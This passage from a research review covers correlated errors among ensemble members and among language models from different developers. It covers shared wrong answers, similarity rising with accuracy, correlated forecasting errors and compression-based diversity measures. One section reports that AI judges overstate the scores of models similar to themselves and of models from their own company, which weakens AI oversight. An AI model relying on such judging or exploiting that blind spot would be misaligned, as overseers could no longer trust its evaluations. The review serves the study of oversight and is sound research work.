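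When 95% or 100% of the training images had the colour, the members were almost certain of their predictions but disagreed on most of the zeros. The mutual information was close to its maximum. With three classes, the maximum is 1.585 bits, reached when each member is certain of a different class. Ensembles trained without the colours gave a wide range of values and rarely disagreed completely. Wimmer and colleagues show these results for the 20% of predictions with the lowest confidence.

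Neither kind of ensemble had been trained on zeros. Judged by disagreement alone, the ensemble trained on coloured digits would look much better at recognising unfamiliar inputs, although it may have learned less about the shapes of digits. Disagreement depends on which rules the training data allow, so comparing it between ensembles trained on different data can be misleading.

Shortcuts don't always cause disagreement. The effect was weaker when the shortcut was a single coloured pixel instead of a fully coloured image. When every training image had such a pixel, the members began to agree again later in training. Wimmer and colleagues note that members can all learn the same shortcut, and can then agree on a wrong answer.

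### Language models from different developers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models that companies train separately, with their own data and methods, make different mistakes. It used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions: HuggingFace's, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the paper counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

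| Collection | Same wrong answer, average over pairs | If wrong answers were chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 60% | 33.3% |

All pairs on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm exceeded the random rate. On Helm, a model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

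The random rate understates how often independent models would agree when both are wrong, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose 70% of mistaken models choose one wrong option, 20% another and 10% the third. Two mistaken models choosing independently with these probabilities would give the same answer 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), not far below the Helm average. This makes shared training a less certain explanation for the agreement, but a user who relies on disagreement to detect errors will still miss those where both models give the same wrong answer.

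Models can also agree because of habits unrelated to the question. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, as would happen if the questions required the same missing knowledge. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. It also depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in every rotation, the remaining pattern was barely significant. Models may still share mistakes, but these results are a reason to be cautious about attributing those mistakes to shared gaps in knowledge.

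### Better models make more similar mistakes

In the analysis by Kim and colleagues, how often two models gave the same wrong answer depended more on their accuracy than on whether they shared a developer. On Helm, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer 2.2 percentage points more often than two models from different companies. Even for models from different companies, the fitted rate of shared wrong answers rose from 60.2% to 73.7% when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

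Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and each question has four wrong options. If they err independently and choose wrong answers at random, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 4 = 65% of questions. If they instead agree on 79%, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.65) / 0.35 = 0.4. Goel and colleagues also use the probabilities the models assign to the options.

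They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity increased with accuracy, especially in models trained to follow instructions. Their preliminary analysis suggested that using a different architecture may not be enough to prevent this. Both studies compared existing models, so neither can show that greater accuracy causes the similarity.

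Shared mistakes also matter when one language model judges another's answers. A judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from their own company. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models and found that each judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. After they accounted for the models' accuracy, the correlation between score and similarity was still 0.35 to 0.65.

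*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that models from different developers also made similar errors in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had pairwise correlations of 0.742 to 0.822, with a mean of 0.771. If the three models' errors were equally large and averaged zero, averaging their forecasts at this mean correlation would lower the mean squared error by only 15% relative to a single model. If the errors were also independent, the reduction would be 67%.

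The correlation between the models' errors may overstate how similar the models are, because part of each error comes from chance in the event itself. If two perfect forecasters both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors will be identical whichever way it lands. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, whose errors are also partly due to chance, but that range comes from an earlier study.

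### Choosing models by how differently they write

Even if models from different developers share many errors, some pairs share fewer than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to identify such pairs without labelled answers. They had 38 models respond 50 times each to 100 open-ended prompts, and used a compression program to measure how much structure two models' responses had in common.

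The program compresses two texts separately and then together. If each takes 100 bytes on its own and the pair takes 150, the distance is (150 − 100) / 100 = 0.5. If the pair takes 200 bytes, the texts share nothing that the program can use, and the distance is 1. Texts can also seem similar just because they use the same characters equally often, so Tieman and Markou repeated the measurement on randomly shuffled text and removed the part of the distance explained by character frequencies.

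They then tested the models on ten sets of questions. Among questions that at least one of two models got wrong, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They corrected this for chance, using the answers of the other 36 models to estimate how likely a model was to choose each wrong answer. A score of 0 is chance level, and 1 is the maximum.

Tieman and Markou found that models shared fewer errors when their writing differed more. The average score for shared errors fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. After they accounted for accuracy and for differences in the meaning of the responses, the rank correlation between difference in writing and shared errors was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). It was negative on all ten sets, but clearly different from zero on only four. Differences in meaning had almost no relation to shared errors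 once they accounted for accuracy.

Even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would predict. But the chance level is calculated from each model's overall error rate, so two models that fail on the same hard questions can exceed it without any closer connection. The effect is also too weak to guarantee that a particular pair will fail independently. Tieman and Markou did not test whether an ensemble of models chosen this way makes fewer mistakes or gives better warnings.
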